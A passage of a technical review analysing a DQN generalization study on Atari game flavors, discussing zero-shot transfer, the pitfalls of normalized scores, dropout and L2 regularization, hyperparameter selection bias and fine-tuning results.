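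*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* describes the scratch score as, in theory, an upper bound on what DQN can achieve in a flavor. Freeway's m1d1 is a counterexample, since the scratch agents scored 0.0 there, below the zero-shot agents' 0.1 and far below the 4.2 achieved by repeating one action.

The agents trained from scratch failed because they never discovered that crossing the road earns a reward. Early in training, an agent moves at random. Three of the joystick's nine positions point upward and three point downward, so a chicken moving at random makes little headway, and in m1d1 every collision sends it back to the start. If it never reaches the top, it never receives a reward, and the agent's value estimates don't favor going up. An agent trained on the default game has already learned to go up, and with further training in m1d1 such agents can exceed 25 crossings. The flavor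 is therefore learnable, even though 50 million frames from scratch were not enough.

The scratch average of 4.8 in m1d0 is similarly misleading. The standard deviation is 9.3, almost twice the average. Because scores can't go below zero, a spread that large means a few runs did very well and the rest scored almost nothing. The figures are consistent with about one run in five making more than 20 crossings, so no agent's score is close to the average.

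The normalized score is misleading in both flavors because the scratch score is below the constant-action score. In m1d1 the formula gives (0.1 − 4.2) / (0.0 − 4.2), or 98%, which would suggest almost perfect transfer even though the agent hardly ever crosses the road. In m1d0 it gives 2,400%. Replacing the scratch score with 25 crossings, which DQN can reach, gives −20% for m1d1 and −24% for m1d0. These scores are correctly negative, since the agent does worse than the constant-action baseline.

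In other games too, the zero-shot percentage depends on how long the scratch agents train. In Breakout's m12d0, the scratch agents' score fell from 67.6 at 50 million frames to 55.2 at 100 million, so the same zero-shot score rises from 63% to 78% of the scratch score. In Space Invaders' m1d0, the scratch agents improved to 979.7, which lowers the zero-shot agent's result from 12% to 8%.

Comparisons between agents and humans have the same difficulty. Rainbow's original median score was about 200% of the customary human baseline, but Toromanoff and colleagues put the same agent at 4.2% of the human world record. For flavors, it would be sensible to report raw scores alongside any percentage and to use the best score that any DQN agent has reached as the top of the scale.

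### Testing the agent as it trains

An agent with a low final score may have played the new flavor better earlier in training. Farebrother and colleagues therefore saved the network every 500,000 frames and ran each saved copy, or checkpoint, for 100 episodes in each target flavor with learning turned off. Training for 50 million frames gives 100 checkpoints per run, so five runs give 50,000 evaluation episodes per flavor.

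If the agent learned a skill that is useless elsewhere, its score in the new flavor should stay flat as its default score rises. If it overfit in the more familiar sense, its score in the new flavor should first rise and then fall.

In Freeway's m1d0 and m1d1, training in the default game improved the agents' play for a while, then made it worse until they could barely cross at all. In m4d0 the score leveled off without falling. None of the other games has as clear a peak as m1d0 and m1d1, and in Breakout the score with invisible bricks kept rising throughout default training.

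The Freeway result is the study's best evidence for overfitting, but the published curves may exaggerate the effect. They use a logarithmic scale, on which a fall from 2 crossings to 0.2 looks as large as a fall from 20 to 2.

The constant-action scores also suggest another explanation for the early peak. An agent that always moves up would make about 5 crossings in m1d0 and 23 in the default. To get from 23 to 31.4 in the default, it has to learn when to wait. If it learns to wait for gaps that are rare in the heavier traffic of m1d0, it may stand at the roadside for most of the episode there. The early agents would then have done better in m1d0 because they responded less to the traffic, not because they had a general skill of dodging cars that they later lost. Counting how often the agent selects "up" at each checkpoint would test this explanation.

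Whatever the cause, an experimenter could not have used scores in the default game to decide when to stop training, because they were still improving. Scores in m4d0 would not have helped either, since they never started to fall.

The lack of a peak elsewhere is harder to interpret. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the other games have more complex dynamics. In Hero's m1d0 and Space Invaders' m9d0, however, the final scores are barely above those of the constant action. If the agents never played much better than that, they had no skill to lose, and a flat curve is weak evidence about overfitting. Breakout is the stronger counterexample because the agents transferred well there and kept improving.

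### Other explanations for the drop

Besides overfitting, the low scores could come from screens that were not in training, dynamics that require a different policy, memorized routes, or too few runs. These causes can act together, and some would look the same in a table of final scores.

Two results count against unfamiliar images as the main cause of low scores in every flavor, although they come from different games. A network's estimates may be unreliable on screens unlike those in its training, but the flavor that changes only the image, Breakout's m12d0, had the highest normalized score, 63%. Freeway's m4d0, which has the default's sprites according to the study's discussion of the results, scored 37%.

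In Space Invaders, m1d0 and m9d0 differ only in whether the aliens are hidden. The zero-shot score is 258.9 in m1d0, where they are visible, and 179.0 in m9d0, where they are hidden. Hidden aliens may therefore lower the score, but the runs vary so much that the difference could be luck. More strikingly, the moving shields already bring the score down to 12% on the normalized scale, even with the aliens visible. The wider ship in m1d1 has a clearer effect, and it changes both the picture and the task. It lowers the zero-shot score by 118.5 points but the score of an agent trained from scratch by only 55.1.

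An experimenter could separate the effects of images and dynamics by changing only one at a time. HackAtari's *Modifications* lists changes to Atari games, including recolored cars and stopped cars in Freeway, which a user can switch on separately or together. If the default agent fails when the cars change color but move as before, the changed image caused the failure. If it copes with new colors but fails when the cars stop, it depends on their movement. The new color has to differ in brightness from the old one to show up in DQN's grayscale images. The stopped cars also have to be out of the chicken's path, so that going straight up would be enough to cross.

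Even if the change in car movement explains the agent's failure, the agent may not have overfit. Cars in default Freeway keep a constant speed, and a policy that relies on this is using a real feature of the game, not a chance feature of the training data. That policy stops working in m4d0 because the cars speed up and slow down. It is fairer to call this overfitting if some other policy would have played both flavors well.

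Running the scratch agents, which trained in m4d0, in the default m0d0 would test this without further training. If they score close to 31.4 there, a single policy can handle both steady and changing speeds, and default training failed to find it. If they score badly, the two flavors may well need different policies, although DQN could also have missed a shared policy when training in each flavor.

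Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the agent memorizes trajectories in Hero. When it starts at level 5, just past the levels it practiced, it scores 82.1, hardly more than the 75.8 from repeating one action. Sticky actions rule out a fixed sequence of moves that ignores the screen, but a network can still learn what to do at each point of a particular maze without learning much else.

Level 5 is also a maze the agent has never seen, so failure there would not show whether the network cannot process unfamiliar mazes or has memorized its old ones.

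Starting the agent in unusual positions within levels 1 to 3 would help show whether it has memorized routes or only has trouble with new mazes. Machado and colleagues describe a similar method, which starts episodes from states taken from a human player's game. An agent that has memorized routes should do badly when it starts off its usual path, even in a maze it has often completed, while one that only has trouble with new mazes should recover. The experimenter needs to choose the starting states carefully, because scores from different states are not comparable and some states may be unusually easy or hard.

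The small number of runs affects every explanation, because with five runs on each side, the difference between two averages must be at least 2.3 times its standard error, and sometimes 2.8 times, to be significant at the usual 5% level. In Freeway's m4d0, the difference between zero-shot and scratch is about 26 times its standard error. The difference is also clear in all three Space Invaders flavors and in Hero's m2d0. But it is only 1.6 times its standard error in Breakout and 1.7 times in Hero's m1d0, even though the two Hero averages are 82.1 and 1,425.2.

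In Hero, it is uncertain how good the scratch agents are, because a few very successful runs probably raised their average. After 10 million frames, when the scratch runs still had similar scores, they averaged 326.9 and already scored clearly higher than the zero-shot agents. In Breakout, it is uncertain whether there was a drop.

Even these calculations are approximate, because at least one of the published standard deviations is puzzling. After 100 million frames of training from scratch in Freeway's m1d1, the average score is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.3. Five non-negative scores that average 2.5 can have a standard deviation of at most 5.6, so either there were more runs than the stated five or the figure measures something else.

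Publishing the score of every run would clear this up and sharpen the comparisons between flavors. The same five networks play m1d0, m1d1 and m9d0 of Space Invaders, so individual scores would show how much each network's score drops when the ship widens or the aliens disappear. Averages alone mix those drops with differences in quality between the networks.

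## Adding dropout and L2 regularization during training

In supervised learning, the usual remedy for a model that does well only on its training data is regularization, which changes training to discourage the model from relying on chance details. Few researchers used it in deep reinforcement learning before 2018. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) suggests this was because regularization has no visible benefit when an agent trains and tests on the same game. Farebrother and his co-authors had other flavors to test on, so they retrained their DQN agents with two standard methods, L2 regularization and dropout, and repeated the zero-shot evaluation.

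### A penalty on large weights

L2 regularization adds a second term to the DQN loss:

L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ Σ θᵢ²

The sum is over all the network's weights θᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary loss. When λ > 0, a large weight lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

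In the earlier network with a single weight, w = 1, x = 2, the error is 0.485 and the step size is 0.1. Without the penalty, the update raised w by 0.097. The penalty subtracts 0.1 × λ × w from that, which is 0.001 if λ is 10⁻² and 0.00001 if λ is 10⁻⁴. (The step size again absorbs a factor of 2.) This hardly changes a single update, but the subtraction happens at every update, so a weight that has no effect on the error slowly shrinks toward zero.

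The penalty also favors some networks over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a car's front and roof always appear together in default Freeway, and each is a feature with value 1 when a car is near. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the action "wait" a value of 2. Their squares sum to 4, 4 and 2, so the penalty favors (1, 1). If a bus then appears with the same front but a different roof, the three networks estimate the value of waiting as 2, 0 and 1. The network with weights (1, 1) avoids the worst estimate, but it does less well than the one with weights (2, 0), which happened to depend only on the front.

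DQN's network has about 1.7 million weights, so even a small penalty on each one adds up. If a typical weight has a size of 0.03, the squares sum to about 1,500. With λ at 10⁻⁴, the total penalty is then 0.15, comparable to the squared error of 0.235 in the example. At 10⁻² it is 15, far larger than the error, and at 10⁻⁶ it is negligible.

### Switching off units at random

Dropout changes how the network computes its estimates during training, without changing the loss formula. On each pass, it sets each unit's output to zero with probability p and usually multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average output the same. Farebrother and colleagues applied it to the three convolutional layers at one rate and to the first fully connected layer at a higher rate, but not to the output layer.

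Suppose three units contribute 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 to an estimate of 2.0, and each drops out with probability p = 0.1. The remaining contributions are divided by 1 − p, so the estimate is 2.0/0.9 = 2.22 if no unit drops out and 1.0/0.9 = 1.11 if only the first does. The estimate still averages 2.0, but its variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions, or 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167. If the target is 2.485, this variance raises the expected squared error from 0.235 to 0.402.

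Training can lower the extra term by spreading the estimate over more units. A hundred units contributing 0.02 each would give the same estimate of 2.0 with a variance of 0.004. In the network's last layer, dropout therefore acts much like an L2 penalty in which each weight is scaled by its unit's output.

Dropout and L2 regularization could each help in a new flavor by making the agent depend less on any one feature of the default flavor, but neither identifies which features will still work in the new one. An agent trained only on m0d0 may spread its estimates over a hundred units that respond to default cars but not to buses.

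### Noise in an agent that collects its own data

In supervised learning, dropout adds noise to predictions about a fixed set of examples. A DQN also chooses the actions that produce its training examples, and an older copy of the network computes the targets. Dropout can add noise to both the action choices and the targets unless the programmer turns it off for those computations.

Suppose "up" is worth 2.0 and "wait" 1.9, and dropout adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each estimate. The agent will then choose "wait" about 24% of the time. Some randomness is useful for exploration, but this adds to the random moves of the ε-greedy rule, and the programmer does not directly set how often the noise changes the agent's choice.

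Dropout noise also tends to make the targets too high, because DQN takes the maximum of its estimates for the next situation, and the maximum of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. Freeway is prone to this bias because six of the 18 actions push the stick upward and should have the same effect. If all six have a true value of 1.5 and the same independent noise as before, the highest estimate averages about 1.627. The excess of 0.127 enters the target and raises the estimate for the previous situation. If this happened at every decision, the estimates would end up too high by 0.99 × 0.127/(1 − 0.99), or about 12.5. That is a worst case, because the six estimates share the hidden units that dropout removes, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and shared errors average out.

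Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, examined the issue for PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy directly, along with a critic that estimates future reward. They point out that noisy actions can end an episode before the agent sees later rewards, and that a noisy critic makes the updates more variable. Unlike DQN, PPO also weights each update by the ratio between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. This ratio becomes erratic if dropout removes different units in the two policies.

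### The search on Freeway

Farebrother and his co-authors chose their settings using only Freeway, training agents in the default flavor and evaluating them in m1d0 and m4d0. They tried five pairs of dropout rates, from (0.05, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.5), with the convolutional rate listed first. That rate rose in steps of 0.05, and the rate for the fully connected layer was always twice as high. For the L2 coefficient λ, they tried the powers of ten from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. They tested the two methods separately and together.

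High dropout rates flattened the learning curves, unsurprisingly, since the noise builds up through the layers. A given path from the screen through all four layers survives with probability 0.95³ × 0.9, or 77%, at (0.05, 0.1), compared with 21% at (0.25, 0.5). The factor p/(1 − p) is also nine times as large at 0.5 as at 0.1.

L2 regularization helped in m1d0 but not in m4d0. Two flavors are too few to show that L2 helps more with unfamiliar images than with unfamiliar movement, even though m1d0 has buses and m4d0 probably has the default's sprites. The traffic in m1d0 is also faster and heavier, and the unregularized agent scores almost zero there, so nearly any change in its behavior could raise the score.

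They chose dropout rates of (0.05, 0.1) and a λ of 10⁻⁴ for all four games. The λ is in the middle of the range they searched, but the dropout pair is the weakest they tried. Because the best pair was at the edge of the search, even lower rates, such as 0.02 and 0.05, may work better still and were worth testing.

### What regularization cost in the default games

After 50 million frames of training, the regularized agents scored lower in all four default flavors.

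| Default flavor | Without regularization | With regularization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 31.4 | 25.9 | −18% |
| Hero | 9,034.4 | 6,505.9 | −28% |
| Breakout | 72.5 | 34.1 | −53% |
| Space Invaders | 698.8 | 623.1 | −11% |

The percentage for Freeway understates the loss, because always moving up scores 23.0 crossings. The unregularized agents scored 8.4 more than that and the regularized agents only 2.9 more, so the regularized agents lost about two-thirds of the learned advantage.

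Regularization may have lowered the performance that the agents could reach, or it may only have slowed their learning. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with dropout took longer to converge, and they trained these agents for twice as many steps as their agents with L2. Longer training in the default flavors would show whether the regularized DQN agents catch up. Within a fixed budget of 50 million frames, regularization reduces performance in either case.

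### Zero-shot scores with regularization

The next table compares the two groups in the nine target flavors, with standard deviations over five runs in parentheses. The last column is the change in the average divided by its standard error.

| Flavor | Without regularization | With regularization | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 (0.2) | 5.8 (3.5) | +3.6 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 (0.1) | 4.4 (2.3) | +4.2 |
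| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 (1.0) | 20.6 (0.7) | +8.8 |
| Hero m1d0 | 82.1 (89.3) | 116.8 (76.0) | +0.7 |
| Hero m2d0 | 33.9 (38.7) | 30.0 (36.7) | −0.2 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 (11.1) | 31.0 (8.6) | −2.0 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 (88.3) | 456.0 (221.4) | +1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 (61.4) | 146.0 (84.5) | +0.1 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 (75.1) | 290.0 (257.8) | +0.9 |

Seven averages rise and two fall, but only the three Freeway gains exceed the threshold for significance of 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. Chance could explain even the large gain in Space Invaders m1d0, where the normalized score rises from 12% to 47%, because the regularized runs vary so much. In m9d0 the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average, so one or two good runs may account for most of the improvement.

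Breakout shows that the gap between training and test scores, a common measure of generalization, can mislead. The regularized agents score lower than the unregularized agents both with visible bricks and without them. Their gap is smaller, however, because they keep 91% of their default score when the bricks disappear, compared with 60% for the unregularized agents.

In Freeway's m1d0 and m1d1, the regularized agents scored 5.8 and 4.4, very close to the 5.0 and 4.2 that an agent gets by always moving up. Regularization may only have made the agents less inclined to wait for gaps in the traffic, without making them better at dodging. Their score of 25.9 in the default mode fits that explanation, since it is not far above the 23.0 from always moving up.

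Two other results suggest that the agents learned more than to always move up. In m4d0, always moving up earns 7.5, but the regularized agents scored 20.6, so they must have been responding to traffic. Their normalized score in that flavor rises from 37% to 58%. In m1d0, the average was 5.8 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the best of the five runs must have made more than seven crossings per episode. At least one agent therefore did noticeably better than always moving up, and others did worse. It would help to know whether the agents chose "up" less often in m1d0 when a vehicle was close.

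Slower learning could also explain the gains in m1d0 and m1d1. Without regularization, scores in these two flavors rose early in default training and then fell. An agent that learns the default more slowly could look better in both flavors after the same 50 million frames. To check this, an experimenter could run an earlier checkpoint of an unregularized agent in m1d0, from the point where it also scored 25.9 in the default. If it makes about six crossings, stopping early would have worked just as well.

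### Choosing the settings without using the test

The Freeway gains have a further weakness. Farebrother and his co-authors chose the regularization settings partly by zero-shot performance in m1d0 and m4d0, then reported both flavors among the tests. They did not use m1d1 in the search, but it differs from m1d0 only in the collision penalty. So all three clear gains come from flavors that guided the choice or from a near copy of one.

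This can inflate the results in two ways. First, the chosen setting may have scored highest by luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good in m1d0, and each is averaged over five runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 crossings, which gives a standard error of 1.6. The highest of the ten averages will then overestimate the true mean by about 2.4 crossings on average. Training new agents with the chosen setting removes this error. Second, the setting may suit m1d0 and m4d0 better than it suits flavors in general, and training new agents doesn't correct for that.

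The other three games are a fair test because their scores were not used to make the choice. In those games, regularization raised four averages and lowered two, but none of the changes was significant.

A better procedure would hold out whole games. Before training, the experimenter writes down the candidate settings, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a setting. For each setting, she trains agents in the default flavors of Freeway, Hero and Breakout and evaluates them in other flavors of those games. She picks the setting with the best average normalized score. Then she trains new agents in default Space Invaders, some with that setting and some with no regularization, and evaluates them once in its other flavors. Repeating this with each game held out in turn gives four tests, and in each test the setting is chosen without using results from the held-out game.

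This is feasible because zero-shot evaluation needs no further training, so the agent from one run in a default flavor can be tested in every flavor of that game. With ten settings and three runs of each, the search takes 120 runs over four games, and the four tests can use the same runs. The final comparison adds 40 more, five with and five without regularization in each game. If the four searches produce very different values, any one setting is unlikely to suit a fifth game.

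An experimenter with only one game could instead hold out one type of change to that game for testing. In Space Invaders, for example, she could choose the dropout and L2 settings using modes 1 to 7, where the aliens stay visible, and test on modes 8 and above.

Both procedures need flavors other than the default for tuning. An experimenter looking only at default scores would have rejected regularization in all four games.

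### Regularization with hundreds of training levels

The clearest early evidence for regularization came from CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a random seed. Training and test levels come from the same distribution, as in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 levels, using L2 weights up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ or dropout rates up to 0.25, and tested them on new levels. Both methods narrowed the gap between training and test scores, but dropout narrowed it less. The best L2 weight was 10⁻⁴, and the best dropout rate was 0.1.

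Farebrother and colleagues chose the same values for λ and for the fully connected layer. The match in λ probably means little, because the effect of a given λ depends on the size of the rest of the loss, which is quite different in PPO, and on how the penalty is written. Igl and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the penalty, which makes the same λ half as strong.

The difference in training data matters more. With 500 levels, a feature peculiar to one level is useful in very few episodes, so a penalty can shrink its weights with little effect on performance and leave the features that all levels share. With a single flavor, a feature that is useful in the default is useful in every training episode, so the data contain no evidence that the cars' constant speed is the feature that will change in m4d0.

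Making the agent's behavior more random improved generalization on CoinRun more than L2 or dropout did. Cobbe and colleagues did this either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by raising PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. They expected smaller gains in games that are already random, and sticky actions add some randomness to the DQN agents' games.

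They also combined L2 with two other methods. Data augmentation covered parts of the screen with randomly colored rectangles, and batch normalization rescaled each unit's output using the average and spread over the current batch. The combination did only slightly better than the best single method, so the methods may largely correct the same problem.

### Keeping dropout noise away from the agent's actions

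Later in 2019, Igl and colleagues found that adding dropout to other methods can make an agent worse. They trained every agent on the same CoinRun task with data augmentation and weight decay, which is equivalent to L2 regularization in plain gradient descent. Adding either dropout or batch normalization lowered scores on new levels, although Cobbe and colleagues' best agent had used batch normalization.

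Selective noise injection keeps the noise only where it might regularize. The agent acts and the critic makes its estimates with the noise suspended, while the policy's update mixes a gradient computed with noise and one without. For dropout, suspending the noise means choosing one set of units to drop and keeping it fixed while the agent collects a batch of data and learns from it. This worked better than restoring all the units. Dropout agents learned faster with selective noise injection, but every dropout version leveled off well below the agents that had only weight decay and augmentation.

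That result raises the question of whether dropout helped in the DQN study, whose main experiments combined it with L2. It comes from only three runs of a different algorithm, so it does not show that dropout hurt DQN. Farebrother and colleagues tested the two methods separately only on Freeway, so it would be worth training agents in all four games with neither method, dropout alone, L2 alone and both.

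Noise did help in the form of an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's internal summary of the screen and penalizes the amount of information in it. Igl and colleagues got their best CoinRun scores by combining the bottleneck with selective noise injection. In a grid world of connected rooms, agents trained this way reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while agents without the bottleneck solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones.

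The newest direct test of dropout also used PPO. In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) tested a dropout rate of 10% on nine Atari games with sticky actions, including Freeway and Space Invaders, and on six games from Procgen, a collection with generated levels. Agents trained with ordinary dropout generally did worse than agents trained without it, and their scores fluctuated more.

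The paper attributes this to collecting data with dropout off but updating the agent with dropout on, which distorts the probability ratio that PPO uses to limit each update. It proposes splitting the updates after each round of play into two phases, the first with dropout on and the second with it off. On Atari and Procgen, including unseen Procgen levels, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained without dropout.

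The Atari result concerns only performance on the training game, since these agents never played another flavor. Two details also weaken the case for dropout. Mohamad and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the updates and reported the better one, which is a milder form of the selection problem in the Freeway search. The better division for dropout was also usually the one that used it for only the first pass through the data, so a little dropout followed by ordinary training seems to work better than dropout throughout. Nobody appears to have tried this schedule with DQN on alternate flavors, though it would take only a few lines of code.

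Another option is to separate the network with dropout from the choice of actions. DroQ, a 2022 algorithm, uses dropout in its Q-networks and in the targets they compute, but a separate policy network picks the actions, as the pseudocode in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) shows. According to Mohamad and colleagues, DroQ learns from nearly as little data as an earlier method with a large ensemble of Q-networks, with much less computation. This speeds up learning on the training task, which is a different benefit from transfer. DQN has no separate policy network, so its closest equivalent would be to turn dropout off whenever the agent acts.

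### Weight decay and normalization since 2025

Recent results on weight decay depend on whether the agent faces anything new. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) trains networks whose units communicate in pulses. The researchers raised the weight decay coefficient λ from 0 to 0.1, but performance got worse with each increase, so they set it to zero. They reason that overfitting is not a central concern because fresh data arrive continuously. The same reasoning could apply to a DQN agent in its default game, where regularization also lowered the score.

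Studies that do test agents in new conditions tend to combine weight decay or other regularization with other changes to training. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a racing drone that flies unseen tracks without fine-tuning. The drone's training combined regularization with varied tracks, informed generation of new tracks and adaptive switching between them. *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes weight decay among several stabilizing settings and states that its results do not isolate the effect of any one of them. Neither study shows what an L2 penalty would do for an agent that trains in a single flavor.

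Zero-shot scores may also not measure the full benefit of regularization, since regularized DQN agents adapted faster when training continued in a new flavor. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studies the related question of how weight decay during pretraining affects a language model's ability to adapt later.

A more direct approach is to penalize weights associated with poor generalization. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains a predictor to estimate how well an agent will generalize based on its weights, then changes the PPO loss to favor weights with better predictions. Agents trained with the new loss generalized better than standard ones on CoinRun and a set of grid worlds. Training the predictor for Atari flavors would require many agents trained on default games, each with zero-shot scores from flavors outside the final test.

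Many recent Q-networks use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input. It isn't random, so it avoids the problems that dropout noise causes when the agent acts. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) places it after the first fully connected layer of an Atari Q-network, where Farebrother and colleagues used their higher dropout rate. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites Gallici and colleagues as having shown that layer normalization stabilizes deep Q-learning.

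Layer normalization also changes what an L2 penalty does. As *Priors Matter* notes, the output of a normalized layer does not depend on the scale of its weights. Halving every weight in the layer leaves the output unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty can shrink the weights without simplifying what the network computes. It still affects learning, because an update of a given size changes small weights by a larger fraction. Mohamad and colleagues describe a related problem with batch normalization, in which growing weights gradually lower the effective learning rate. A λ of 10⁻⁴ from the original DQN network would therefore need retuning in a network with normalized layers.

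## Fine-tuning the agent in the new flavor

After the zero-shot tests, Farebrother and his co-authors continued training their default-trained agents in each of the nine target flavors. Regularization had produced few clear gains in the zero-shot tests, but it made a large difference after this further training.

### Copying the weights and training again

After 50 million frames in m0d0, the experimenter copies the network's weights into a new agent, sets the emulator to the target flavor and trains for another 50 million frames. Farebrother and colleagues reported scores after 10 million and 50 million frames in the target flavor. With one update every four decisions, 10 million frames allow 500,000 updates.

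There are two sets of fine-tuned agents, which differ in their starting weights. Plain fine-tuning starts with weights from ordinary default training, while regularized fine-tuning starts with weights from default training with dropout and L2 regularization, at the settings chosen on Freeway.

It is unclear whether dropout and L2 regularization were still used during fine-tuning in the target flavor. If they were, the regularized agents' advantage could come partly from regularization at this stage, and not only from better starting weights.

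The exploration schedule is also unclear. If ε went back to 1 and fell to 0.01 over a million frames, about half of the new agent's first 200,000 moves were random, and in Freeway a chicken that moves at random makes almost no progress across the road. If ε stayed at 0.01, the old policy produced nearly all the early data. Anyone repeating the experiment should report both choices and whether the replay buffer started empty.

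### Scores after 10 and 50 million frames

The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in parentheses. The frame counts cover only the target flavor, so they exclude the 50 million frames the fine-tuned agents had already trained on in the default flavor.

| Flavor | Scratch, 50M | Scratch, 100M | Plain, 10M | Regularized, 10M | Plain, 50M | Regularized, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
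| Freeway m1d0 | 4.8 (9.3) | 7.5 (11.5) | 2.9 (3.7) | 20.2 (1.9) | 22.5 (7.5) | 25.4 (0.2) |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.0 (0.0) | 2.5 (7.3) | 0.1 (0.2) | 18.5 (2.8) | 17.4 (11.4) | 25.4 (0.4) |
| Freeway m4d0 | 29.9 (0.7) | 32.8 (0.2) | 20.8 (1.1) | 22.6 (0.7) | 31.4 (0.5) | 32.2 (0.5) |
| Hero m1d0 | 1,425.2 (1,755.1) | 5,026.8 (2,174.6) | 220.7 (98.2) | 322.5 (39.3) | 496.7 (362.8) | 4,104.6 (2,192.8) |
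| Hero m2d0 | 326.1 (130.4) | 323.5 (76.4) | 74.4 (31.7) | 84.8 (56.1) | 92.5 (26.2) | 211.0 (100.6) |
| Breakout m12d0 | 67.6 (32.4) | 55.2 (37.2) | 11.5 (10.7) | 48.2 (4.1) | 69.1 (14.9) | 96.1 (11.2) |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 753.6 (31.6) | 979.7 (39.8) | 617.8 (55.9) | 701.3 (28.5) | 926.1 (56.6) | 1,033.5 (89.7) |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 698.5 (31.3) | 906.9 (56.5) | 482.6 (63.4) | 656.7 (25.5) | 799.4 (52.5) | 920.0 (83.5) |
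| Space Invaders m9d0 | 518.0 (16.7) | 567.7 (40.1) | 354.8 (59.4) | 519.0 (31.1) | 574.1 (37.0) | 583.0 (17.5) |

Regularized fine-tuning has the higher average in all nine flavors at both points. To account for the spread between runs, the next table shows each difference divided by its standard error, assuming five runs per average. As before, this ratio needs to reach about 2.3 to 2.8 for the difference to be significant.

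| Flavor | Regularized minus plain, 10M | Regularized minus plain, 50M | Regularized 50M minus scratch 50M | Regularized 50M minus scratch 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | +9.3 | +0.9 | +5.0 | +3.5 |
| Freeway m1d1 | +14.7 | +1.6 | over 100 | +7.0 |
| Freeway m4d0 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +6.0 | −2.5 |
| Hero m1d0 | +2.2 | +3.6 | +2.1 | −0.7 |
| Hero m2d0 | +0.4 | +2.5 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Breakout m12d0 | +7.2 | +3.2 | +1.9 | +2.4 |
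| Space Invaders m1d0 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +6.6 | +1.2 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | +5.7 | +2.7 | +5.6 | +0.3 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | +5.5 | +0.5 | +6.0 | +0.8 |

After 10 million frames, the regularized agents were clearly ahead in every flavor except the two Hero flavors. After 50 million, only Hero m1d0 and Breakout were clearly above the threshold, and four flavors were close to it. Outside Hero, regularization mainly sped up adaptation. The unregularized agents were catching up by the end, and in Freeway m1d0 they improved from 2.9 crossings to 22.5.

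These results are stronger evidence for regularization than the zero-shot scores are. The significant zero-shot gains were all in Freeway, the game used for hyperparameter tuning, but the fine-tuning gains at 10 million frames also appear in Breakout and Space Invaders.

The nine wins out of nine are not independent, though, because flavors of the same game share their starting networks. A lucky set of default-trained Space Invaders agents, for example, would raise the scores in three rows of the table at once. Counting by game instead, the probability that all four would favor regularization by chance is one in sixteen.

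### When training from scratch does as well

Agents fine-tuned with regularization score higher than agents trained from scratch for 50 million frames in eight of nine flavors. The exception is Hero m2d0, where play starts at level 10 and the fine-tuned agent scores 211.0 to the other's 326.1. Compared with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, the fine-tuned agents score higher in six flavors and lower in both Hero flavors and Freeway m4d0.

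Only two of those six wins are clear, Freeway m1d0 and m1d1, where most agents trained from scratch never learned to cross the road. The three Space Invaders differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and Breakout is borderline. In Freeway m4d0, the agents trained longer from scratch win by 0.6 crossings, which would hardly matter in practice.

Plain fine-tuning also has a higher average score than training from scratch in seven of nine flavors when each gets 50 million frames in the target flavor, although its lead in Breakout is negligible. The two exceptions are in Hero. In m2d0, plain fine-tuning reaches 92.5 and training from scratch reaches 326.1, a gap of 3.9 standard errors. The old weights were a worse starting point there than random ones, a clear case of negative transfer between two flavors of one game.

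A larger experiment supports the view that ordinary weights are usually worth reusing. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) studied all 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They used Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average. They took agents trained in the ordinary way on the default variants and fine-tuned them in new variants for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the 200 million used to train an expert for each variant. Most cases showed positive transfer, meaning that the earlier training improved learning or its outcome in the new variant.

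They also chose the training settings for fine-tuning separately, from a range slightly adapted to favor fast learning. A step size that suits random weights may be too large for weights that are already useful, or too small for a short run. Regularization might have less of an advantage over the plain DQN agents if their settings were tuned the same way.

Rusu and colleagues still found limited success in variants that combine several changes, which they attribute to strong interactions between the changes. Their list of each variant's changes also settles two doubts about the flavors in the DQN study.

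Freeway's m4d0 flavor keeps the default traffic density and changes only the vehicles' speeds. After enough training, the plain, regularized and scratch agents all make between 31 and 33 crossings in it, as many as the default agents make with steady traffic. The zero-shot score of 15.8 was therefore low because of what the agents had learned, not because changing speeds make the game much harder.

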